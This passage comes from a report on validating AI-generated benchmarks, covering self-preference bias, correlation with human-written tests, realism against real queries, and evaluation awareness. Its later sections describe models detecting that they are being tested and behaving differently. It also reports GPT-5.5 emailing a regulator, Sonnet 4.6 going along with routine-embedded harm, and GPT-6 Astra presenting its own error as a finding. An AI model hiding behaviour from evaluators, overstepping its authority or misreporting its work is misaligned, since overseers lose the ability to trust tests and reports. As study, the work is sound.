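|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and scores the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

The bias grew for all three models when they also did the scoring, but by very different amounts. GPT's bias came mostly from the texts it wrote, and Claude's from its scoring. Replacing only the scorer would therefore have removed most of Claude's bias but very little of GPT's.

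Models probably have an advantage on texts they wrote themselves because they write repetitively in languages they know poorly. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT's contained heavy repetition, and a model translated its own repetitive text better than the other models did. Claude's texts had none, which fits its small bias from writing. For all three models, Xu and colleagues found a smaller bias from writing in the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts than in the 50 least varied. GPT's was −0.195 in the most varied texts and −0.296 in the least varied.

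The prompt can add to this advantage. When a model had to supply a translation along with its text, it seemed to avoid text it couldn't translate well. On Bemba, Gemini's error score was 8.5 when it wrote only the texts and 2.7 when it also wrote translations. A generator that writes questions and answers together may avoid difficult questions in the same way, though this should be less likely if it can read the answer in a passage.

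Most of these results come from languages with little training text, and none of the texts came from source documents. Xu and colleagues chose these languages because leading models translate common ones almost perfectly, so there are hardly any differences to measure. When the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias never exceeded about 0.15 of a rank in either direction.

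In the same study, the models also wrote and judged open-ended requests to a chatbot. Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias on these requests in English or Korean, but GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 of a rank in both languages, nearly as much as in Bemba. Benchmark builders therefore can't assume that working in English removes the problem. Source documents might reduce it by giving the generator more varied material, but the study didn't test that.

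### When a model is right to prefer itself

A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this using tasks with known correct answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, without being told which model wrote each answer. When exactly one answer was right and the strongest judges chose their own, they were usually correct. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer.

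But the same model also preferred its own answer in 86% of the cases where it was wrong and the other model was right. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when its opponents are weak, and the opponents here included models with one or two billion parameters. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 disagreements, and the judge always chooses it when it is right. If the judge also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other five, it does so about 99 times in total and is correct in 96% of those. Against an equally good opponent, its answer would be right in only 50 of 100 disagreements, but it would still choose that answer 93 times and be correct in only 54% of those.

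Self-preference is therefore most harmful when comparing closely matched models. Having the judge reason before its verdict substantially reduced the preference for wrong answers on the mathematics and knowledge questions, and models trained to reason at length showed this preference least often. The study covers only scoring, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would also help a model write a fairer test.

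The translation results also suggest that self-bias doesn't hide large differences between models. When Xu and colleagues had the three leading models test three weaker ones on Bemba, all the leading models ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third, with gaps of about half a rank or more between neighbours. This isn't a direct test of self-bias, because none of the leading models was being ranked, but a bias of 0.3 would be too small to reverse gaps of that size. In the rankings they gave each other, the leading models were at most 0.19 of a rank apart, less than the self-bias of any of them.

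Using more than one generator can show whether a result depends on which model wrote the test, but only if the builder assigns the work carefully. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models on emotional support. To check robustness, it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the scenarios for four topics and GPT-5.4 for the other three. Any difference between the two sets could therefore come from the topics as easily as from the generators.

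Their evidence of stability concerns the models that played the user and judged the responses, rather than those that wrote the scenarios. One of their main findings was that GPT-5 scored 2.4 points lower than GPT-4.1, on a ten-point scale, at holding back unwanted advice. The gap was still between 1.4 and 2.2 points when they used models from three different families to play the user. Judges from five families also broadly agreed on how the tested models ranked. This makes a biased judge an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't settle whether the scenarios favour the models that wrote them.

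The builder of the invented test could measure self-bias by having two models, A and B, each write one item from each of the 200 seed documents and then take both sets. Suppose A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.74 on A's items, while A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.70 on B's items. A leads by six points on its own items and trails by four on B's, so the two models' self-biases add up to ten points. Differences in the difficulty of the sets and the overall ability of the models cancel out. This method doesn't require a human test, but it doesn't show how the ten points divide between A and B. With 200 items per set, the standard error is around six points, so a difference of this size could still be chance.

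Current models fall short of good human work on some open-ended tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

In an earlier round of the same project, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model that misreads its own mistakes like this would be a poor reviewer of test items it wrote.

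These tasks have no single correct answer, so they resemble behavioural scenarios more closely than Chen and colleagues' mathematics problems do. A builder who uses a model to score such responses can mix in some human responses that experts have already judged better, and count how often the model ranks its own responses above them.

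## Agreement with tests written by people

Builders usually validate a generated test by running the same models on it and on a human-written test of the same subject, then correlating the results. The correlations for SILENCER in the previous section came from a comparison of this kind. Pearson's $r$ uses the scores themselves and reaches 1 when a plot of one test's scores against the other's forms a rising straight line. Spearman's $\rho$ uses only the models' ranks, and Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs of models:

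$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tests. $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both tests rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they rank in opposite orders.

None of the three measures depends on the level of the scores. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower on the generated test than on the human-written one, all three would still be 1. A high correlation is therefore evidence that the same model will usually score highest on both tests, but not that the questions are equally hard or cover the same topics. It also doesn't show that the answer key is right, since a wrong answer in the key often lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

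High correlations also come easily when the models differ a lot. Suppose a model's score on each test is its general ability plus a deviation specific to that test. If abilities have a standard deviation of $\sigma_\theta$ across models and the deviations one of $\sigma_e$, then

$$r = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

When deviations are 4 points and the models' abilities vary by 15, the correlation between the two tests is 0.93. It drops to 0.36 among closely matched models, whose abilities vary by only 3 points. Someone choosing between the leading models needs the lower figure, but a study that mixes small old models with large new ones will report something like 0.93.

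### The MMLU replication

*YourBench* attempts to replicate seven subjects from MMLU, an older exam-style benchmark. For each subject, the program used a few Wikipedia pages to write multiple-choice questions in MMLU's style, at a cost of less than $2. Eight models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 72B, then answered both sets of questions.

The models' average scores over the seven subjects had a rank correlation of 1.00 and a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between the generated tests and those written by people. But across the 56 separate combinations of subject and model, the Pearson correlation was only 0.38. There were seven averages according to the main text and eight according to the appendix; eight matches the number of models.

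The published scores show where the two versions disagree. For each of four subjects, the table gives the average score over all eight models and the correlation between the two versions.

| Subject | MMLU | Generated | Correlation within subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 83% | 48% | 0.99 |
| World religions | 81% | 53% | 0.97 |
| Astronomy | 75% | 67% | 0.93 |
| Virology | 51% | 58% | 0.87 |

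Within each subject, models ranked similarly on the two versions, but the versions differed in which subjects were hard. Social science was the easiest of these four subjects in MMLU and the hardest in the generated version. The 56 points reflect both this difference in subject difficulty and the differences between models. Averaging each model's scores over subjects removes the effect of subject difficulty, because every model took the same seven.

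That is fine for ranking the models, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what a model is good at. For example, Qwen2.5 72B did better on social science than on virology in MMLU (91% against 56%), but worse on the generated questions (52% against 65%).

Averages can also hide a reversed ranking within one domain. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% in every domain of a human-written version of the invented test. The generated version gives the same scores for software, health and finance, but 60%, 70% and 80% for energy. Its averages are 75%, 70% and 65%, so the overall rank correlation is 1.00 even though the correlation for energy is −1.00.

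The perfect ranking in *YourBench* also involved some luck. Averaged across subjects, Qwen1 72B leads Qwen2.5 7B by 2.7 points on MMLU but by only 0.2 points on the generated questions. A new set of generated questions could easily have reversed the order of these two models.

Shashidhar and colleagues describe the generated questions as harder, which is true on average but not for virology or anatomy. In social science, seven of the eight models scored 80% to 92% on the original and only 46% to 52% on the replica, and the reason is unclear. Some generated questions are probably faulty, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Human raters found 15% of the questions generated from other documents to be faulty. At that rate, a model that scored 91% on the original would still score about 81% on the replica if it guessed among four options on the faulty questions. Either the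 replica's questions ask about more obscure details, or a much larger share of them are faulty than in the set the raters saw.

### How the choice of generator changes the agreement

The first version of Majurski and Matuszek's *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.96 and a Pearson correlation of 0.79 with human-written questions from five datasets. The final version (2026) reports 0.91 and 0.74. As in *YourBench*, the higher figure comes from comparing models across all datasets together, while the lower one uses a separate point for each combination of model and dataset.

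These figures come from a pool of five generators. The final version also gives results for single generators, some of which were much worse.

| Generator | Multiple choice: $r$ | $\rho$ | Open-ended: $r$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of five | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
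| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

GPT-4.1-mini wrote questions so easy that all the models scored near 100%, which left little variation to correlate. Its rank correlation on multiple choice was still 0.75, which could look acceptable if a paper reported nothing else. The pool also did much worse at ranking models on open-ended questions (0.61) than on multiple choice (0.91), so validation in one format may not hold for the other.

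Llama 4 Maverick did best on multiple choice, possibly because it had also edited the human-written questions. Most of those questions had no wrong options, and some made sense only next to their passage, so a model had to invent the options and clarify the wording. Llama 4 Maverick did this in the first version of the study, which may have made the human test more like its own. Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewording and saw little difference when they inspected the results.

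The final version adds a replication of six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The replication used gpt-oss-120b's textbook questions, whose faults an earlier section described. The Pearson correlation was 0.78 and the rank correlation was 0.83, which is fairly good given that nobody had matched the textbooks' topics to those of MMLU-Pro.

In the same study, Majurski and Matuszek generated one test from a review of prosthetic hands and another from a survey of contamination in AI benchmarks. The two tests ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.91 on multiple choice and 0.97 on open-ended questions. Strong models do well on almost any test, so two tests can agree this closely without measuring knowledge of the same subject. It would therefore be useful to report a generated test's correlation with human-written tests on both the same subject and an unrelated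 one. If the two correlations are nearly equal, the first is weak evidence that the generated test measures the intended subject.

### Valid questions that are too easy

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, measured validity and difficulty separately. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests: DROP, which requires reasoning about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA, which is about negation. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. In an edited passage, the fire destroys the guitar as well. A model that understands the negation should answer the question correctly for both passages.

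The instructions for the original human writers worked badly as prompts. Gill and colleagues wrote new prompts that led the model through the task in steps. They had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first that passed a series of filters. One of the researchers then judged 73% of a larger sample of CondaQA questions to be valid, and 89% of the DROP questions.

Sixteen language-technology researchers and doctoral students compared human and generated material in random order. For CondaQA, they rated 65% of the generated questions and 58% of the human ones valid. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. With just over 30 pairs per test, the gaps amount to two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP, so the generated questions seem to have followed the guidelines about as well as the human ones. Gill and colleagues suspect that simplicity helped the generated questions,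 since human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely and added flourishes.

For the difficulty comparison, one researcher removed the invalid generated items. Three people then answered each remaining item, and Gill and colleagues kept those on which at least two agreed. The table shows accuracy for CondaQA and, for DROP, a score for how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

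| Tested model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions than on those written by people, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. On DROP, the order of the five models stayed the same despite the large change in difficulty, so the rank correlation is 1.00. On CondaQA, the rank correlation is −0.30, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first.

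Some of that reshuffling could be chance. The percentages are consistent with a set of 116 human-written questions, which would give each score a standard error of about four points. The generated version wasn't easier by every measure. When a model had to answer a question correctly for the original passage and all three edits to get credit, Llama 3.3 70B scored 51% on the human version and 36% on the generated one, while GPT-4o scored 37% on the human version and 48% on the generated one.

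The DROP gap may also exaggerate the advantage of human writers, because they had to write questions that BiDAF, an early reading-comprehension model, answered incorrectly, and the generated questions did not have to meet this requirement. A builder could add a similar rule to a generator, although Gill and colleagues warn that selecting questions because a model fails them can produce unnatural ones.

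These results are the opposite of those in *YourBench*, where the generated questions were harder on average. Differences in the tasks may partly explain this. Gill and colleagues gave the tested models the passage, so obscure facts didn't make the questions harder, whereas MMLU-style questions test what a model remembers. The checking also differed. Gill and colleagues removed invalid and ambiguous items by hand before comparing difficulty, so they could be fairly confident that a low score meant a hard question. Without that step, scores can fall because the questions are harder or because they are flawed. Before claiming that a generated test is harder, a builder should have people check the items that most models fail.

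### Ranking search settings and ranking models

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) found in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* that a generated test can be reliable for one decision and unreliable for another. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from passages found by searching a collection of documents. The study used two public collections and two from the software company Pega. For each collection, GPT-4o wrote 100 unfiltered questions and answers, and the human-written sets had 94 to 100 questions.

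In one experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers and only the search settings changed. The system retrieved up to one, five or ten passages that met a minimum match score, or ten with no minimum. These four settings ranked in mostly the same order on the generated and human-written tests. Kendall's $\tau$ averaged 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which measures shared wording, and 0.67 with a measure of similar meaning. Four settings form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.67. Retrieving more passages also usually improved scores on both kinds of test, which made the order fairly easy to reproduce.

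In the other experiment, the search settings stayed the same and five different models wrote the answers: GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7B Llama model. The two kinds of test often ranked the models differently, and $\tau$ was negative for some combinations of dataset and measure. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that differences in style matter more when different models write the answers. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it wrote. But the rankings disagreed even on measures that don't use the reference answers, so GPT-4o's answer style can't be the whole explanation. The generated questions were also generally more specific than the human ones.

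Even for search settings, agreement was close to zero on context precision, which reflects whether the most relevant passages come first (average $\tau$ of 0.08). The top passage was usually enough to answer the generated questions, but often not those in most of the human-written sets, where the system limited to one passage did clearly worse. This fits how the generator works, since it writes each question from a single document. Someone tuning a search system on such questions might conclude that retrieving one passage is good enough.

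### Grading the generators

A correlation with one human-written test says little about how well the same generator would do on another subject. Zheng and colleagues therefore built *BenchBench* to grade the generators themselves. Six models wrote tests in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, and ten models answered them. The study uses four groups of criteria:

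- whether the items are valid
- whether they match the requested topics, formats and difficulty
- whether they separate strong models from weak ones and preserve an established ranking
- whether models do better on tests from their own family, and whether items meant to expose weaknesses do so

The third group includes *discrimination*, which is the correlation between getting an item right and doing well on the other items. Discrimination is high when strong models tend to get the item right and weak ones tend to get it wrong. A negative value often means that the answer key is wrong or the question is misleading.

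| Generator | Average discrimination | Items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.301 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.205 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.213 | 7.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.241 | 10.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 0.209 | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.189 | 14.1% |

Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between the two columns and conclude that many tests that look hard are actually faulty. That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only these six rows, and without GPT-5 mini it weakens to about −0.15. The study's other main result is a rank correlation of 0.37 between how well models write tests and how well they answer them. This is just as uncertain because so few models did both, but it doesn't support choosing a generator by its benchmark scores alone.

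The results by subject are more useful to a builder. Qwen3-Next came last overall but had the highest discrimination of the six on computer science in Chinese, at 0.434. Llama 4 Maverick lost 6% of its items on computer science in English and 24% in Chinese. The generated tests also preserved the ranking of models much better in some subjects than in others. A builder should therefore try several generators on the actual documents before choosing one.

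Zheng and colleagues also had two people check 146 generated items for fatal flaws. The two agreed on 97.3% of the items, but they flagged only five between them, and the agreement rate implies that both flagged only one of the five. The audit suggests that fatal flaws are rare, but it can't show which generator produces fewer.

### Ten criteria for a generated test

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator, BenchMaker, and ten criteria for judging benchmark generators. BenchMaker starts from a description of what to test, without source documents. The 2025 preprint defines the criteria as follows.

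| Criterion | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Correct and clear items | Score from a judging model |
| Fit with the request | Score from a judging model |
| Variety of words | Entropy of word frequencies |
| Variety of meaning | Average distance between embeddings |
| Variety of knowledge | How much the pattern of right and wrong answers across models differs between items |
| Accurate difficulty labels | Rank correlation with the models' error rates |
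| Hardest items | Error rate on the hardest group |
| Effectiveness | Pearson correlation with a human-written test |
| Robustness | Correlation between tests from reworded requests |
| Efficiency | Time and cost |

The judging model, Qwen-Plus, gave harder problems lower correctness scores on MATH, a human-written set that Yuan and colleagues treated as fully correct. It wrote longer analyses for these problems, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. Once Yuan and colleagues controlled for analysis length, difficulty no longer had a significant effect. To remove this bias, they correct each generator's score for analysis length. Otherwise, a generator could improve its score by writing easier questions.

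The BenchMaker preprint reports a Pearson correlation of 0.967 with MMLU-Pro across 12 models, and the final version reports 0.969 across 21. With GPT-4o mini as the generator, each item cost half a cent. The preprint describes BenchMaker's tests as equal or superior to human-written ones on all metrics, while the final version describes them as comparable on most. The objections above also apply to these high correlations, which compare overall scores and depend on how much the models differ.

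The preprint's results on difficulty are probably more useful in practice. When GPT-4o mini tried to write language-understanding questions at a requested difficulty, the request had almost no relation to how often other models failed them (a rank correlation of 0.02). Asking it to rate the finished questions barely helped (0.09). What worked much better was having it answer each question $T$ times and counting how often its answer $\bar{a}_i^j$ differed from the key $a_i$:

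$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[\bar{a}_i^j \neq a_i\right]$$

This raised the correlation to 0.42. BenchMaker then gives the generator the items with the highest $\beta_i$ as examples and prompts it to write a harder one.

The drawback is that a model also disagrees with the key when the key is wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items have a wrong key, and the model usually disagrees with the key on 80% of those and on 20% of the sound ones. A builder who keeps only the disputed items gets 80 faulty ones and 180 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 31%. BenchMaker reduces this risk by having the model compare the reasoning behind the key with the reasoning behind its own most common answer and choose between them. But the same model wrote both, so a person should still check the hardest items before they enter the test.

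## Agreement with real use

Even human-written tests may be very different from what people ask in practice. Predicting how well a system will serve its users therefore also requires comparing the test with real queries.

Questions generated from documents differ from real queries because the generator reads a passage and asks about something in it. The collection therefore always contains the answer. People ask because they don't know the answer, and they often don't know whether the collection has it. The generator also has the passage's names and terms available and tends to write a full, precise sentence, while a person may type two words. Because the generator works through the collection document by document, its questions also cover pages that hardly anyone opens.

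### Questions to a university chatbot

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared generated questions with real ones for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, using its default settings. In a survey, 89 students supplied 322 different questions they had recently needed answered.

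| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Questions about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Questions about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Share of the three most common source pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single page with the answer | 0% | 49% |

Generating more questions wouldn't have closed these gaps. A random sample of 165 generated questions covered 93% of the categories in the full set, and further questions mostly added new pages. Students asked about the academic calendar in 7.5% of their questions, but none of the 1,851 generated questions fell into that category.

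Kucia and Gawlik then measured how often three search methods placed the right page among the first five results. Of the students' questions, they could use only the 165 that had a source page.

| Search method | Generated | Students' | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings (ChromaDB) | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Embeddings (Qdrant) | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings and keywords (Qdrant) | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
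| Always the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | |

On the students' questions, the best search method did no better than a program that always returned the five most requested pages. The comparison is a little unfair to the search methods, because no one can identify those pages before seeing the questions. It still shows that a score on real queries needs a baseline too, since a system can do fairly well just by favouring popular pages.

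Kucia and Gawlik conclude that testing on the generated questions instead of the students' reverses the choice of search method. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because the scores of 0.545 and 0.527 differ by only three correct results out of 165 (90 and 87). A more convincing finding is that adding keywords helped by almost five points on the generated questions and not at all on the students', while making every search slower.

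All these scores leave out the other 157 student questions, which depended on personal circumstances, required live data or were too vague to match to a page. The right response to such a question may be to look something up elsewhere, ask what the student means or admit that the answer isn't available. A builder can create some such items by generating a question from a document and removing that document from the collection, as long as no other document contains the answer.

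The students' questions aren't a perfect sample of real use either. People filling in a survey may write less than they would to a chatbot, and a few keen respondents could have supplied many of the questions.

### Queries from an encyclopedia's logs

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compares search methods using 1,000 real queries from the search logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia and another 1,000 that GPT-5.2 generated from the encyclopedia's articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each generated query once as a keyword phrase and once as a natural question. The methods that need the least computation use ordinary search. In those that need more, a language model first adds related terms to the query or writes an imaginary answer to search with.

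In this study, "coverage" is the share of queries for which a method finds at least one source. Hussain and Nielbo report that the synthetic queries suggest more than 90% of cases need the resource-intensive processing, compared with 27.8% of real ones.

The 27.8% and the figure of more than 90% measure different things. The first is the share of real queries for which a low-compute search, combining keywords and embeddings, found nothing. The second seems to reflect how often compute-intensive processing found a source for synthetic queries (93–95%), including many for which the low-compute search would also have found one. The low-compute search found nothing for roughly 21% to 38% of the synthetic queries, depending on their wording, and the 27.8% for real queries falls in the middle of that range.

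Another result is better evidence that synthetic queries can lead to the wrong decision. Hussain and Nielbo tested a procedure that first tries a search requiring little computation and uses a language model only if that search finds nothing. On real queries, its answers scored 0.14 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those from always using the most computationally intensive method, and it took about a third less time. On the synthetic keyword phrases, its answers scored 0.14 points lower. A builder who tested only on those phrases might have chosen the slower method, even though it gave worse answers to real queries.

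GPT-5.2's original queries averaged 21.5 words, even though it had received real queries as examples of style. The keyword phrases averaged 6.5 words, close to the real queries' 7.0, but making generated queries shorter isn't enough to make them realistic, because the wording matters too. A real user searched for "human anatomy", which is easy to match to an article, while one generated phrase, "impressionism French painting 19th-century style", combines several terms that may not appear together anywhere.

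### Scores and rankings

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examines 82 queries from a 2023 comparison of search systems. People wrote 51 of them, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older model, wrote 13. The synthetic queries were longer, and systems generally scored higher on them. Systems that used GPT models had an additional advantage on GPT-4's queries. The ranking of the systems changed less than their scores, but 31 synthetic queries are too few for a firm conclusion.

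A different mix of queries, like a change in domain weights, can still reverse a ranking when the systems have different strengths, as the encyclopedia's search methods do.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before releasing a system. That is too few to compare similar systems, but enough to reveal a large mismatch between the benchmark and real use. If half of all real queries have no answer in the collection, a random sample of 100 will estimate that share with a standard error of five percentage points.

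### When a scenario looks like a test

In behavioural scenarios, realism also matters because a model may behave differently than it would with real users if it detects from an implausible setting that it is being tested.

For *Pressure Reveals Character*, people rated the realism of 100 of the benchmark's 904 scenarios, with five raters per scenario. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.86 for plausibility and 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt. The published overall realism score is higher, at 4.10, because it also includes ratings for clarity, relevance and whether the scenario tests the intended behaviour, and a scenario can score well on those three without being realistic.

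Human ratings also can't show whether a model would realize it is being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) measures this more directly. Petri is an auditing tool in which one model plays the user and simulates the tools in a conversation with the tested model. A judge then looks for signs that the tested model suspects it is being tested, such as a comment in its reasoning.

Anthropic tried two ways to reduce such suspicion. A classifier checked each of the auditor's messages before the tested model saw it and sent it back for rewriting if it seemed unrealistic. People also revised the auditor's instructions, for example by adding specific names and places so that the auditor had less to invent. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated test awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the revised instructions alone.

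A builder can't remove every clue that a scenario is a test. Inconsistent tool results can be fixed, but a scenario about misusing confidential data has to give the model access to confidential data. Anthropic also found that some models missed opportunities to misbehave when these came later and were surrounded by routine material. A lower rate of bad behaviour may then mean only that the model didn't notice the opportunity. The builder can check whether the model opened the relevant file or mentioned the relevant fact.

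### Comparing tests with real transcripts

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore showed the tested model two transcripts, one from a Petri test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test about 50% of the time.

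They also tried to improve the tests by using more computation. For each turn, the auditor drafted four possible messages. A second copy of the tested model criticized each draft over two rounds of revision, then picked the one that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Test judged more realistic | After the extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
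| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Stronger models seem to be better at spotting tests. In a related experiment with ordinary Petri tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the test more realistic 66% of the time, compared with 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7.

For coding scenarios, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the tested model inside the software that people use with it, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but the other models gained three percentage points or less.

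A model might recognize many of these tests from their subject alone, because attempted sabotage is rare in ordinary conversations. To rule this out, Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated 50 real coding tasks and compared each recreation with the original transcript. With either technique alone, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each picked the recreation as the real transcript less than 20% of the time, so something in the simulated setting must also reveal that it is a test.

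Making the scenarios more realistic also made them match the intended test less closely. For GPT-5.5, the score for this match fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was much smaller for the other three models.

It also raised the score for worrying behaviour for three of the models and lowered it for GPT-5.5. In the original scenarios, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, usually when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The realistic versions never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests in the original tests, but often went along with similar harm when it was part of routine work. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look worse or better than it is.

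### Test awareness in the latest models

The problem has grown with recent models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning expressed much more awareness of evaluations than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, according to the newsletter Transformer. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence about its alignment. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on test awareness.

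OpenAI then found more signs of test awareness in its November 2026 model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

How often a model mentions being tested is only a rough guide to how often it recognizes a test. Claude Mythos Preview commented on possible tests about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, attributes the increase more to additional refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. The count may also be too low for GPT-6 Astra, which puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did and so may recognize tests without mentioning them.

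### How often a failure happens and whether it can happen

Not every test should resemble everyday use. If a test for rare, serious failures copied everyday frequencies, it would contain almost none of the situations in which those failures occur. The builder has to decide whether to estimate how often a failure occurs in use or to find out whether it can occur at all.

Suppose a hospital's staff have 100,000 conversations a month with a model, and in 1,000 of them a requested dose conflicts with a safety alert. The model makes a serious mistake in 5% of those and in 0.01% of the rest. If $w_k$ is the share of situation $k$ in real use and $f_k$ is the failure rate in that situation, the overall rate is

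$$p = \sum_k w_k f_k = 0.01(0.05) + 0.99(0.0001) \approx 0.0006$$

or about 60 failures per 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 200 conversations would include about two with a conflicting dose, and there is an 89% chance that it would contain no failures at all. If the builder instead writes 200 scenarios that all involve a conflicting dose, the model will fail about ten of them. This is a much better way to discover the problem, but the 5% failure rate is more than 80 times the rate in real use.

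To estimate the hospital's failure rate, the builder has to multiply the 5% by the 1% share of such conversations, the same kind of weighting used for domains. That gives 50 failures per 100,000 conversations. The other ten failures come from ordinary conversations, which the test left out. The estimate also assumes that the 200 scenarios are typical of real dose conflicts. If the builder chose the most difficult ones, the estimate will still be too high.

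| | Estimating frequency | Searching for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | At random from real use, or at random within groups | Wherever failures seem most likely |
| Weights | Each group's share of real use | None |
| Result | A rate with a margin of error | The failures found and the number of attempts |

Incident reports are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. They describe cases that went wrong and leave out the thousands that went well, so a benchmark builder can't calculate a failure rate from them without separate data on usage. The average score in Anthropic's Petri tests doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs in real use either, because it depends on how many scenarios could bring out that behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

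Repeated attempts widen the difference. In one comparison, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor go back and try other approaches, which gave a median of eight attempts per scenario with Sonnet 4.6. The worst attempts showed more concerning behaviour than the tests with extra computation per message, but they were less realistic. Even if every attempt were realistic, the worst result would be a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves. A model that misbehaves in 5% of independent attempts will do so at least once in eight attempts about 34% of the time.

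### Estimating rates from real conversations

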